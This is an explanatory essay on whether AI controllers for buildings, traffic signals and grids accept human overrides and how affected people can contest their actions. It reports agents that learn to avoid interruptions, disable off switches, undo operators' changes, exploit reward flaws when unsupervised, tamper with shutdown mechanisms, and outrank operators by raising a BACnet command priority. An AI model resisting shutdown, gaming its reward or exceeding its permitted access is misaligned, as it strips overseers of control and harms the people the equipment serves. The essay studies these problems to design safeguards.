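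| Wait for a judge who errs 20% of the time | 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 | 4.4 |

The incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

U is the value of the action to the human, E is the average over what the AI considers possible, and π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action of that value. Here Δ is 6 with the perfect judge and 3.4 with the fallible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. The gain comes from what the human knows and the AI does not, for instance that another chiller is about to break down.

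If the judge errs with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e. This is better than acting at once if e is below 6/13, or about 46 percent, so even a poor judge is worth consulting when the AI is this unsure. If better sensors raise the chance of success to 95 percent, acting at once is worth 8.5, while waiting for a judge who errs 20 percent of the time is worth only 7.4. Waiting is then better only if the judge errs less than about 9.5 percent of the time. A more accurate AI therefore has less reason to defer, unless its operators improve too.

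In some cases this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the AI calculates Δ from its own estimates, so if it is 95 percent sure and wrong, it will bypass the human when human judgement would help most.

People may err less often when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model this. In the chiller example, one such operator would wrongly stop the good action 27 percent of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12 percent of the time. Waiting would again be worth about 4.4. Real operators don't always fit this pattern, since those at Three Mile Island made their worst mistake when the stakes were highest.

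Later work suggests that deference is less reliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that a robot has less incentive to let itself be switched off if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each know things that the other does not. Giving either more information can make the AI defer to the human more often or less often. A better display for the operators, or more sensors for the AI, could therefore make the AI defer less, even in this idealised game.

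Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty about the goal is not enough if engineers choose the wrong way for the AI to learn it. For example, if engineers define comfort as few complaints, the AI may be unsure which temperatures keep complaints down and learn from every call to the front desk. But it would have no doubt about the definition, so it would gain nothing from a manager's objection that many tenants are cold and have given up complaining.

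### When the override comes after the effect

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off at zero, which fits an override made before the AI acts. In buildings and on grids, people often intervene after it has acted. The value is then −c, where c is the loss from reversing the action, including any harm done before the equipment recovers.

In the chiller example, a perfect judge reverses only the bad actions, so accepting a late override is worth 7 − 0.3c. If c is more than 20, a perfect judge would leave even a bad result alone. A judge who errs 20 percent of the time reverses 38 percent of all actions, including most of the bad ones and some of the good ones, so accepting that judge's late override is worth 4.4 − 0.38c.

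| Cost of reversal | Perfect judge | Judge who errs 20% of the time | Act and block any override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 3.4 | −0.2 | 1 |

If the loss from reversing an action, c, is more than about 9, an AI that reasoned this way would do better to block the fallible judge's override than to accept it. It would do better still to ask before acting, which is worth 4.4 minus the loss from the delay. With this judge, asking first beats accepting a late override whenever the loss from the delay is less than 0.38c. If c is 5, for example, the AI should be willing to lose up to 1.9 by waiting.

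If an action's effect can't be reversed, overriding the AI afterwards can stop only its next command. An AI that defers to people only after it has acted therefore gives them much less control over a reservoir's gates than over a corridor's lights.

### How a controller can learn to avoid overrides

The robot in the off-switch game reasons about the person at the switch. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn the most reward, can also lead a controller to avoid overrides without such reasoning.

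*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside. This cuts the average reward for carrying to at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it carried boxes.

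Whether a program learns this lesson depends on a detail of the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of values Q(s, a), the total reward that the program expects after taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the old value part of the way towards a new target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next.

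Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning calculates as if the best available action will come next, while Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, even if a person imposed it.

An office building's controller could learn to work around its manager. Each noon, it picks one of two ways to save electricity. Letting the offices warm up in the afternoon earns a reward of 10, and cutting the ventilation in the evening earns 6. The manager dislikes warm offices and overrides the controller on 80 percent of afternoons, which reduces the reward for the first option to 2, so the controller could learn to cut the ventilation instead.

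If we ignore the small effect of γ, Sarsa gives the afternoon plan a value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, so it switches to the evening plan. Q-learning still gives the afternoon plan a value of 10 and tries it again every day. The Sarsa controller would switch once the manager overrode it on more than half of afternoons. The evening cleaners would then have to work in stale air. The manager would see the overrides stop and might conclude that the controller had improved, though its program contains no representation of a manager.

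Orseau and Armstrong call a program safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa does not. A small change gives Sarsa the property too. When a person intervenes, the modified program calculates its learning target from the action it would have chosen itself.

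The proof relies on an override that can sometimes fail, which engineers could not accept in a physical switch. If an override always takes effect in some situation, the program may never learn what its own choice would have led to. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the override fail at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Under one of their schedules, it could still fail 7 percent of the time after a million decisions, which would take a controller that acts every five minutes more than nine years. Designers can choose a much lower failure rate, but it cannot be zero from the start in every situation.

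#### What the program records

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that a program can learn from its current behaviour and still ignore overrides. Virtual Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa, does this because its learning target uses its own choice of next action. This contradicts some researchers' view that how a program responds to overrides depends on whether it learns the value of its current behaviour, as Sarsa does, or of the best possible behaviour, as Q-learning does.

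They also tested what programs do under supervision. Each program could perform a task for real or in a simulation, and in either case it could earn more by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If it chose the real task, a supervisor checked how it would behave in the simulation and stopped it if it would exploit the flaw there. Langlois and Everitt trained each program 100 times, with the same result every time:

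- Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in the real task, and the supervisor stopped them.
- Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody would stop it.
- An evolution strategy, which searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward overall, behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.

Langlois and Everitt consider the programs that got caught arguably the best of the four because those programs made the faulty reward obvious, even though they earned the least. Similarly, a building controller that provokes an override every afternoon is annoying, but it shows the manager that something is wrong with its goal.

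A program that doesn't resist overrides because it doesn't take them into account may also fail to account for damage to itself. In another test, programs could drink whisky that made their later actions unreliable. Two programs that had learned to leave an off switch alone drank the whisky. Two others avoided it but disabled the switch. A building controller that behaved like the first two might never adjust to a sticking valve.

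Engineers can influence this by choosing which command the program records. Q-learning ignores the override if the program records the command that the equipment carried out. If the program records only its own command, Q-learning treats the override as part of how the building behaves and also learns to work around it. A Q-learning controller that never reads BACnet's "overridden" flag could therefore end up cutting the evening ventilation, as the Sarsa controller did.

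In the off-switch game, an override is evidence to the AI that its plan was bad. A safely interruptible program does not draw that conclusion, and Orseau and Armstrong assume that engineers have already given it the right reward. A reasonable compromise for a building is to have the learning algorithm ignore overrides while people review them and correct the reward.

A program that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to prepare for scheduled interruptions, for example by cooling the building before a chiller is serviced. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that such interruptions may need a completely different solution.

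### Penalties for closing off options

An AI may accept every override and still do something that no override can reverse. Some researchers therefore subtract a penalty from the AI's reward when its actions close off options:

score = r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, and s′ is a baseline state to compare it with. The function d measures how far the two differ, and β sets how much the difference matters.

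Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the difference by what the AI could still bring about:

d = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all N possible states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the AI could get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The full measure, called relative reachability, counts only losses in reachability.

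Suppose a reservoir can be full, half full or empty, and a drought prevents it from refilling. When it is full, the AI can reach all three states. Releasing half the water makes one state unreachable, so d is 1/3, and releasing all of it makes two unreachable, so d is 2/3. A simpler measure, based only on whether the AI can get back to the baseline, sets d to 1 in both cases. Suppose also that releasing half the water gives a reward of 4, releasing all of it gives 4.5, and β is 3. With relative reachability, the AI releases half, which scores 3 against 2.5 for releasing all of it. With the simpler measure, it empties the reservoir, which scores 1.5 against 1 for releasing half, because releasing half already brings the maximum penalty.

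Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses

score = r − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the AI could achieve an extra goal i after action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The extra goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in their tests. This works because breaking a machine gets in the way of many different goals, probably including the one that the engineers should have specified.

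#### Harmful undoing

Both methods need a baseline, and a badly chosen one can make the AI undo things that people want to keep.

| Baseline | What the AI compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the AI began | It resists changes made by other people |
| Inaction | The world if the AI had never acted | It undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped only its latest action | It has no reason to repair earlier damage |

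An AI that uses the starting state as its baseline may treat an operator's override as a change to prevent. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. On a power grid, such an AI might close a switch that a repair crew had opened.

The inaction baseline caused the opposite problem. An agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. With some versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A heating AI might similarly save a pipe from freezing, collect its reward and turn the heat off again so that the pipe bursts.

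Stepwise inaction removes this incentive because the AI is penalized only once for each action. But it also removes the reason to offset a harmful delayed effect that is already under way, as Flo noted in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter. If the AI has opened a valve that will flood a basement in an hour, the penalty gives it no reason to close the valve.

Doing nothing may be dangerous. For a car on a winding road, it means a crash, so a penalty that compares the AI's effects with those of inaction would ignore coffee spilled in the car. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) makes clear that a baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. An engineer who has defined a safe state for a smoke fan can't assume that state will serve as the baseline.

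The penalty can discourage the AI from accepting shutdown. An AI has more options when it is on than when it is off, so a penalty only for lost options does not apply to disabling the off switch. With the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. Turner and colleagues therefore penalise any change, though this also discourages improvements.

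The simplest version of Turner and colleagues' method still let the agent disable a switch that would have ended the test two steps later. The method looked only one step ahead, when the agent would still have been running either way. If staying on is the only extra goal and the discount factor γ is 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. Comparing the action with an actual shutdown would raise the penalty to 250. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing longer stretches of the future.

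All these tests used small grid games. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that no one could calculate exact reachability for anything much more complex, because they would have to calculate it for every pair of states. A building's engineers could still apply the idea to a few quantities that are slow or impossible to restore, such as stored water or the charge in a backup battery.

### Thornley's theorems and the replies

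In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about how widespread shutdown resistance might be. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarizes them as showing that agents meeting modest-looking conditions often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the first theorem in detail. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley assumes that:

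- its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
- if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C;
- it favours a higher chance of a better outcome;
- exchanging equally good outcomes within a gamble makes no difference to it;
- it plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards;
- it cares about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

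The agent will therefore reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The only exception is an agent with no preference either way.

Thorstad accepts the first five assumptions for the sake of argument but questions how the theorem applies once somebody has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise usually prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The request also gives the AI information, as in the off-switch game, because people rarely ask for a shutdown when nothing is wrong.

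This reply works well for an AI that cares what people want or trusts their judgement. It helps less with the AI that cuts electricity bills, because its goal includes neither. Thorstad argues that an AI can be imperfect and still be far from indifferent enough to people to cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Infrastructure operators have to meet a stricter standard, because an AI that doesn't threaten humanity can still ruin a storeroom full of medicine by delaying an override for two hours.

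Thorstad also disputes a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar about situations unlike any in training. They assume that an AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. In some new situations, staying on would serve most of those goals. Thorstad replies that training carries over to new cases. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This argument is more convincing for a language model trained on a vast range of text than for a controller trained on one building's records, though such a controller can do less to prevent a shutdown.

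#### Ways around the theorems

Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. A controller built this way would try to save as much electricity as possible by noon if it shuts down at noon, and as much as possible by evening if it runs until evening. It would have no preference between the two shutdown times, so it would not give up anything to change how long it runs.

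Cullen and colleagues trained agents in grid games to choose at random between a short game and a long one, with nearly optimal results by their own measures. Thorstad objects that these measures miss a loss of performance, because the agents choose at random even when making the game longer would let them collect far more coins. A building controller trained this way might similarly neglect the battery that keeps it running through a power cut. Its owner could fix that particular problem cheaply by using a separate charger for the battery.

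Other theorists rank obedience above the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human and can block its own shutdown, shut itself down or defer to the human. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of a lower-ranked value, such as saved electricity, can outweigh a higher-ranked one, such as obeying a shutdown command. According to *The Law of Stop*, a ranking of this kind proposed by Benavoli works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state. Without a fallback controller, for example, an AI that obeys a shutdown command could leave a hospital without cooling.

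Conitzer suggests building an AI whose main goal is for people to switch it off. The proof by Soares and colleagues shows the risk that such an AI might do harm to provoke a shutdown. Anyone who connected one to a power grid would have to make sure that damaging the grid could never help the AI get shut down.

Even if an AI obeys an order to shut down, what it started may keep running. *Human Control* (2023) separates the AI's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which has to include any other agents the AI has created. In a building, someone may also have to clear the AI's last command.

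### Narrow controllers and planning agents

Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to make simple programs shut down at the press of a button. Problems arise when an AI is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking people out of pressing it or creating other agents that have no shutdown button. How far the arguments apply therefore depends on what the software can learn, predict and do.

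| Argument | Rule-based controller | Narrow learning controller | Capable planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting its goal or its off switch | No | Only if its permitted actions affect the switch | Yes |
| Deferring because a person may know better | No | Only if engineers build in a model of the person | Yes |
| Learning to work around overrides | No | Yes | Yes, if it keeps learning |
| Harmful undoing | Only if engineers program it | Yes, with a badly chosen penalty | Yes, with a badly chosen penalty |

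The cooling AI that Luo and colleagues tested chose settings for chillers and pumps. It could not talk an operator out of intervening or copy itself to another computer, so Thornley's theorems have little bearing on it. But a short list of permitted actions does not prevent every workaround. The office controller that moved its savings to the evening, for example, used only ordinary ventilation commands.

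*ShutdownMod* (2026) notes that some current AI models have tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, so the concern that planning agents may resist being overridden is no longer only theoretical.

An AI agent with a general login to a building's control system may be able to do far more than its task requires. It could outrank the operator by moving its BACnet command from priority slot 12 to slot 7. An agent trying to reach a target temperature might do this to fix a command that had no effect, without intending to resist the operator. The building's owner can prevent this by letting the agent write only to slots 9 to 16, and can also keep a hand switch on the motor that works whatever the agent writes.

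## How an affected person can show that an automatic action was wrong

A building's owner can restrict what an AI may command and install a manual switch in case that restriction fails. Tenants, drivers and electricity customers can rarely do either. They learn about an automatic action from its effects, and they need evidence if the operator denies that anything went wrong.

Suppose a courier's van waits more than two and a half minutes at a traffic light and misses a timed delivery. To show that the AI running the signal was at fault, the courier has to establish four things:

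- which system set the light, since it could have been the AI, an old timing plan or an officer at the police panel;
- what inputs the system used, such as counts from the road's vehicle detectors;
- who had authorised it to act, and within what limits;
- how long the van would have waited otherwise.

The courier's challenge can fail on any of these points. If an officer was holding the cross street's green for a fire engine, the AI was not controlling the signal. If a detector was broken, the AI may have responded sensibly to false data, and the courier's complaint is about maintenance. If the van would have waited just as long under the old plan, the AI caused no loss. But if the AI exceeded the limits the police had set for it, the courier hardly needs to argue that its plan was bad.

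The operator holds almost all of the evidence an affected person needs. A courier's phone may have recorded when the van stopped and moved off, and a tenant can buy a cheap thermometer that logs the temperature of a bedroom. Such records can prove the effect, but they don't identify the command that caused it.

### A yellow light in Oregon

Automatic decisions are easiest to challenge when they follow a published rule. In 2013, Laurie Järlström received a ticket from a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon. Her husband Mats, who had trained as an electronics engineer in Sweden, began studying how engineers choose the length of a yellow light. The yellow light had a fixed length, so no AI was involved.

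The usual formula for a flat road is

y = t + v/(2a),

where y is the length of the yellow, t the driver's reaction time, v the speed of the car and a a comfortable rate of braking. It comes from a simple argument. A driver who sees the yellow needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. Anyone closer than that has to carry on, and at a steady speed v takes at most t + v/(2a) to reach the junction. A yellow of that length lets every driver either stop comfortably or enter before the red.

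If a driver travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) takes 1 second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the yellow light should last 1 + 15/(2 × 3) = 3.5 seconds. The driver needs 52.5 metres to stop.

Järlström's objection was that drivers who turn don't keep a steady speed. Suppose a driver just under 52.5 metres away has to slow to 6 metres per second for the corner. The driver reacts for 1 second, brakes for 3 seconds and covers the last 6 metres in 1 second, which makes 5 seconds in all. With u as the speed at which the car enters the junction, the longer formula is

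y = t + (v − u)/a + u/(2a).

If u equals v, this formula gives the same answer as the original. For the turning driver, the original makes the yellow light 1.5 seconds too short, so even a careful driver can enter on red.

When Järlström took his findings to Oregon's engineering board, it fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence. He sued in federal court. The board conceded that it had violated his right to free speech and returned the money, and in December 2018 the court ruled that he could also call himself an engineer. The ruling did not decide how long a yellow light should last, but in 2020 the Institute of Transportation Engineers, whose guidance many American road authorities use, published a recommended practice for timing yellow lights that allows for drivers who slow down to turn. Authorities decide for themselves whether to adopt it.

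Järlström could make his case with algebra and a stopwatch because the formula was public and the yellow light lasted equally long in every cycle. Even so, the new guidance came about seven years after the ticket. The courier is challenging a learned controller, which has no short formula to check and may never repeat the green time it gave that morning, so the challenge depends on what somebody recorded at the time.

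### Records in buildings, on roads and on the grid

Building control systems keep trend logs, which list measurements and commands with the time of each. The installer decides which values to log and how often, commonly every few minutes. If an AI closes a fresh-air damper for ten minutes and the system takes a reading only every fifteen, the closure may not appear in the log.

Many controllers store the log in a fixed amount of memory and overwrite the oldest entries. A log with room for 1,000 readings goes back about ten days if it records one every fifteen minutes, but less than 17 hours if the owner has it record one every minute. Older readings are lost unless a central computer has copied them. The owner or a maintenance contractor normally holds the log, so a tenant has to ask for it.

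A trend log shows a fan's speed but not who set it. BACnet's record of where commands came from covers only the present. A tenant who complains a week later needs past records, which exist only if someone set up the system to keep them.

Traffic signals in the United States often keep much finer records. In 2012, engineers from Indiana's transport department, Purdue University and several manufacturers published a shared list of numbered event codes, *Indiana Traffic Signal Hi Resolution Data Logger Enumerations* (Sturdevant, Overman and colleagues). A controller that uses the codes logs the time of each event, such as the start of a green light or a car's arrival at a detector, to a tenth of a second. Li, Hainen and colleagues (2020) revised the list under the same title. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes the Indiana research as the basis of signal-performance programmes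 across the country.

Each line of the log has a signal number, a time, an event code and a parameter. One code is for manual control, so the log can show that an officer took over at the cabinet. When a new timing plan arrives from the control centre, the log records the plan's number but has no field for whether an engineer or an AI chose it. The courier would also need the control centre's records to find that out.

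Road authorities hold these logs and generally decide how long to keep them. Lack of storage is a poor reason to delete them early. According to Traffic Control Corp's *Understanding Traffic Log Fields*, a supplier's guide, 387 signals in Seminole County, Florida, produce nearly 9 gigabytes a day. That is about 23 megabytes per signal, or a little over 3 terabytes a year for the county, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. The guide also warns that a missed detection looks like low demand, and that a clock that has drifted can make events seem to have happened at the wrong time.

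Some authorities let outsiders see data on how their traffic signals perform. CDOT, Colorado's transport department, has a web portal with charts for individual signals, including pedestrian delay and how each green light ended. A driver with a complaint could start there, although the raw log is more useful for reconstructing one vehicle's wait.

High-voltage grids have the most precise clocks, because engineers need to know which of several nearly simultaneous failures came first. NERC (2014), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, required event recorders to stay within 2 milliseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. Two recorders that meet this limit can still differ by up to 4 milliseconds, so engineers can be sure of the order of events on different recorders only when the recorded times are more than 4 milliseconds apart.

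The rules for wind farms, solar farms and batteries are looser in places. EPRI's *Disturbance Monitoring Requirements in IEEE 2800-2022 and NERC Reliability Std PRC-028* (2024), a slide deck from an American electricity research institute, compares two of them. NERC's standard allows a timing error of 1 millisecond in recordings of a whole plant but 100 milliseconds in those of a single unit, such as one inverter. The engineering standard IEEE 2800 is a thousand times stricter on both. Under the looser limit, two inverters could disconnect almost a fifth of a second apart and be recorded in the wrong order, making it difficult to prove which one started a cascade.

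Precisely timed recordings help an affected person only if they can still be retrieved. The older NERC standard required owners of power lines and power stations to be able to retrieve recordings of a disturbance for ten calendar days. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-002-5* (2023), these owners are responsible for having adequate data and must supply it on request to NERC, its regional bodies and the organisation responsible for that part of the grid. They don't have the same duty to affected customers, such as a shop whose frozen stock thawed. The recorders are also on the high-voltage network, so they may not have recorded what a switch in the shop's own street did.

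| | Building trend log | Traffic-signal event log | Grid event recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time resolution | Commonly one to fifteen minutes | 0.1 seconds | Clocks within 2 milliseconds under the NERC standard |
| Retention | Until the memory is full, unless somebody copies it | Up to the road authority | Retrievable for ten days under the older NERC standard |
| Who holds it | Owner or contractor | Road authority | Owners of power lines and power stations |
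| Can it distinguish an AI's command from an operator's? | Only if somebody logs the source of commands | It shows manual control at the cabinet, but not who chose a remote plan | No, because it records what a breaker did and when |

The last row shows the biggest gap for anyone challenging an AI's action. A recorder may prove to the millisecond when a breaker opened, but the record of who sent the command is in the control centre's computer. If the AI uses an operator's login, that record names the operator instead of the AI. System operators can avoid this cheaply by giving each AI its own account and logging every change it makes to a timing plan, setpoint or breaker position under that account.

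### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these records. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

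The system's supplier must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The organisation that uses the system must do the same with the logs it controls, under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both must keep them longer if the system's purpose requires it, though other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

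These duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | Start of the logging duties |
|---|---|
| New high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| New high-risk AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk AI intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
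| Other older high-risk AI | Only after a significant change in its design |

A city that installed an AI traffic controller in 2026 therefore has until August 2030 to comply, but a private grid company that installed a high-risk system the same year may never have to comply if it doesn't significantly change the system's design.

It is not always clear which systems count as high-risk. Under the 2026 regulation, software is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for convenience or for performance unrelated to safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to draft guidelines, classes an AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not a platform that forecasts electricity demand or one that only analyses traffic flow. An AI that keeps an office comfortable would probably also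 fall outside the rules.

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. AI that looks for anomalies in grid data is on the high-risk list if it supports decisions about critical functions, but on the list of systems that are not high-risk if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. The same product could fit both descriptions, and a utility could choose the second to avoid the logging duty, so the final guidelines need a clearer distinction.

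The logs required by Article 12 are also meant for identifying risks and monitoring how the system performs, not for helping someone like the courier. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so a traffic AI's log could satisfy an inspector and still lack the detector counts for a particular morning. Keeping logs for six months is much better than keeping them for ten days, but a court claim can easily start later, so anyone who suspects that an AI caused damage should write to the operator at once and ask it to preserve the records.

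### Replaying the junction

Even a perfect log covers only what happened. To show that the AI caused a delay, the courier also needs an estimate of what would have happened without the AI.

For software, researchers can get close to a direct test. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used one to measure how well AI models find the decisive mistake in another AI agent's failed task. The agents worked in a simulated online shop, issuing refunds and correcting stock. A model picked one step in the failed run and proposed a different action. The test program then restored the shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the new action and let the agent continue, repeating this process for a total of five runs.

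The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so Canale and Soulis also replayed its original action five times from the same point, as a placebo, and subtracted that success rate. The best of 13 models raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis caution that an action can rescue a task without showing where the trouble began.

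An analyst can feed the recorded arrivals into a model of the junction and run it twice, once with the AI's plan and once with the fallback plan that would have been in force without the AI. The comparison needs a model because the original traffic conditions can't be recreated on the street.

Suppose each cycle lasts 90 seconds and starts with a red for the courier's road. The fallback plan ends the cycle with 30 seconds of green. The AI had cut that to 20 and given the other 10 to the cross street. One car crosses every 2 seconds, so 15 can cross in each fallback green but only 10 in each of the AI's. The queue left at the end of a cycle is

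new queue = max(old queue + arrivals − capacity, 0).

The replay starts at 8:00:00 with an empty road, and the detector log gives the arrivals.

| Cycle | Arrivals | Queue left under the AI's plan | Queue left under the fallback plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 | 0 |

The van arrives at 8:04:50, 20 seconds into the fourth cycle, as the sixth vehicle of that cycle. Under the AI's plan, nine cars are left over from earlier cycles, so the van is fifteenth in line. Ten vehicles cross in the fourth cycle, and the van crosses fifth in the next green, at 8:07:20. Under the fallback plan, it is sixth in line and crosses at 8:05:42. The AI's plan made it wait 150 seconds instead of 52, a difference of 98 seconds.

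The courier's phone shows that the van crossed at 8:07:26, six seconds later than in the model. Subtracting the fallback result from the real time would attribute a 104-second delay to the AI, including the model's six-second error. Comparing the two model runs avoids this, which is also why Canale and Soulis replayed the original action.

The run with the AI's plan also checks the model. If the analyst had assumed that one car crosses every 2.3 seconds, only eight would get through each of the AI's greens and the van would not cross until about 8:08:51, which contradicts the phone record.

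#### How model error limits the claim

The same check can't reveal every mistake. Suppose that a queue from the next junction left room for only ten cars per cycle on the road ahead. The AI's plan let through ten cars a cycle anyway, so the model would fit the record just as well. But the fallback plan's longer green would then have been largely useless. The van would have crossed at 8:07:10 under that plan, so the AI's plan would have delayed it by 10 seconds instead of 98. The courier can't tell from this junction's signal log whether there was such a queue, and would need a camera image or the log from the junction ahead.

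Analysts can estimate the usual size of such errors by replaying mornings when the fallback plan was in use and comparing the predicted crossing times with the recorded ones. If the estimated difference between plans is usually accurate to within 40 seconds, the courier can claim a delay of roughly 58 to 138 seconds. The estimate for a single vehicle is often much less accurate. A van that only just makes a green in the model may have missed it in reality and waited most of another cycle. With an error of 100 seconds either way, the courier could not use the replay to show that the AI had delayed this van at all.

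Averages over many drivers are more reliable. If 200 drivers each have an error of 100 seconds and the errors are independent, the error in their average delay is about 100/√200, or 7 seconds. A bus company or the residents of a street could therefore have a strong case even when a single driver does not. But averaging does not remove errors that affect everybody, such as those caused by a blocked road ahead.

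Even if the courier proves that the AI caused the delay, the AI may still have been right. If the extra 10 seconds of green on the cross street saved 40 drivers there 15 seconds each, that is ten minutes in total, and the road authority could reasonably defend its plan. The courier's case is much stronger if the AI acted on false inputs, for example if a camera mistook the parked bicycles for a queue. A fair replay would also compare the AI with an ordinary signal that responds to detected vehicles, because an old fixed plan may be so poor that almost any AI looks good beside it.

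### An explanation without control

Operators could give people more of this information at the time of the action. A design project for Amsterdam tried this with electric-car charging. The city had 452 stations that varied their charging speed with the load on the grid and the supply of solar power. The researchers called the system AI, although its rules always gave the same result for the same conditions.

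The design team built a full-size cardboard copy of a charge point with a tablet on top. The screen listed the rules that set the charging speed, such as priority for shared cars, and showed how each rule was affecting the current session. At the end, the driver got a receipt with the total charge, any rule changes during the session, and a code for downloading a copy.

Researchers put the copy next to real chargers at a fast-charging site in the Netherlands and asked nine drivers, two women and seven men, to use it while thinking aloud. A researcher changed the screens with a hidden remote control. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each driver.

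Many of the drivers mistook the list of rules for a menu and tried to pick an option. Some found the list far too long to read when they only wanted to charge the car. One driver, on realising that nothing on the screen could be changed, asked, "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?" Most were fairly indifferent to automation itself. They objected most to the priority for shared cars, a political choice that the screen had made visible.

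The receipt was good initial evidence for challenging a decision, since it recorded what the system had done and under which rules, but none of the nine participants suggested using it that way. Asked what they would do if they disagreed with a decision, one said they would complain on Twitter and most said they would look for another charge point, an option that drivers at a traffic light don't have.

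A study of nine drivers with a cardboard prototype can't show how common these reactions are. The drivers were mostly well educated, and their charging speed did not really depend on the screen. But the finding is plausible, and it gives operators a reason to build the complaint route before they refine the explanation. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology that includes the charging case, calls for citizens' feedback to become part of how public AI systems develop.

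### A challenge route on every action record

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes connecting the complaint to the record. It examined 63 public papers and documents about software agents to see which controls a reader could clearly identify. A record of the agent's actions was clear in 37, and a way to undo or repair an action was clear in two. A way for somebody to challenge an action was clear in only one, a general design framework that did not describe a working agent.

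The survey covers only what developers have published, so some systems may have better controls than it found. Shi and DiFranzo also chose detailed documents, and one person did most of the classification. Even so, a few disputed cases could not explain the gap between 37 and one.

They suggest seven questions that a reader should be able to answer from the record of an important action. Their examples don't include traffic signals, but the questions fit the courier's case well.

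| Stage | What the courier would need to find |
|---|---|
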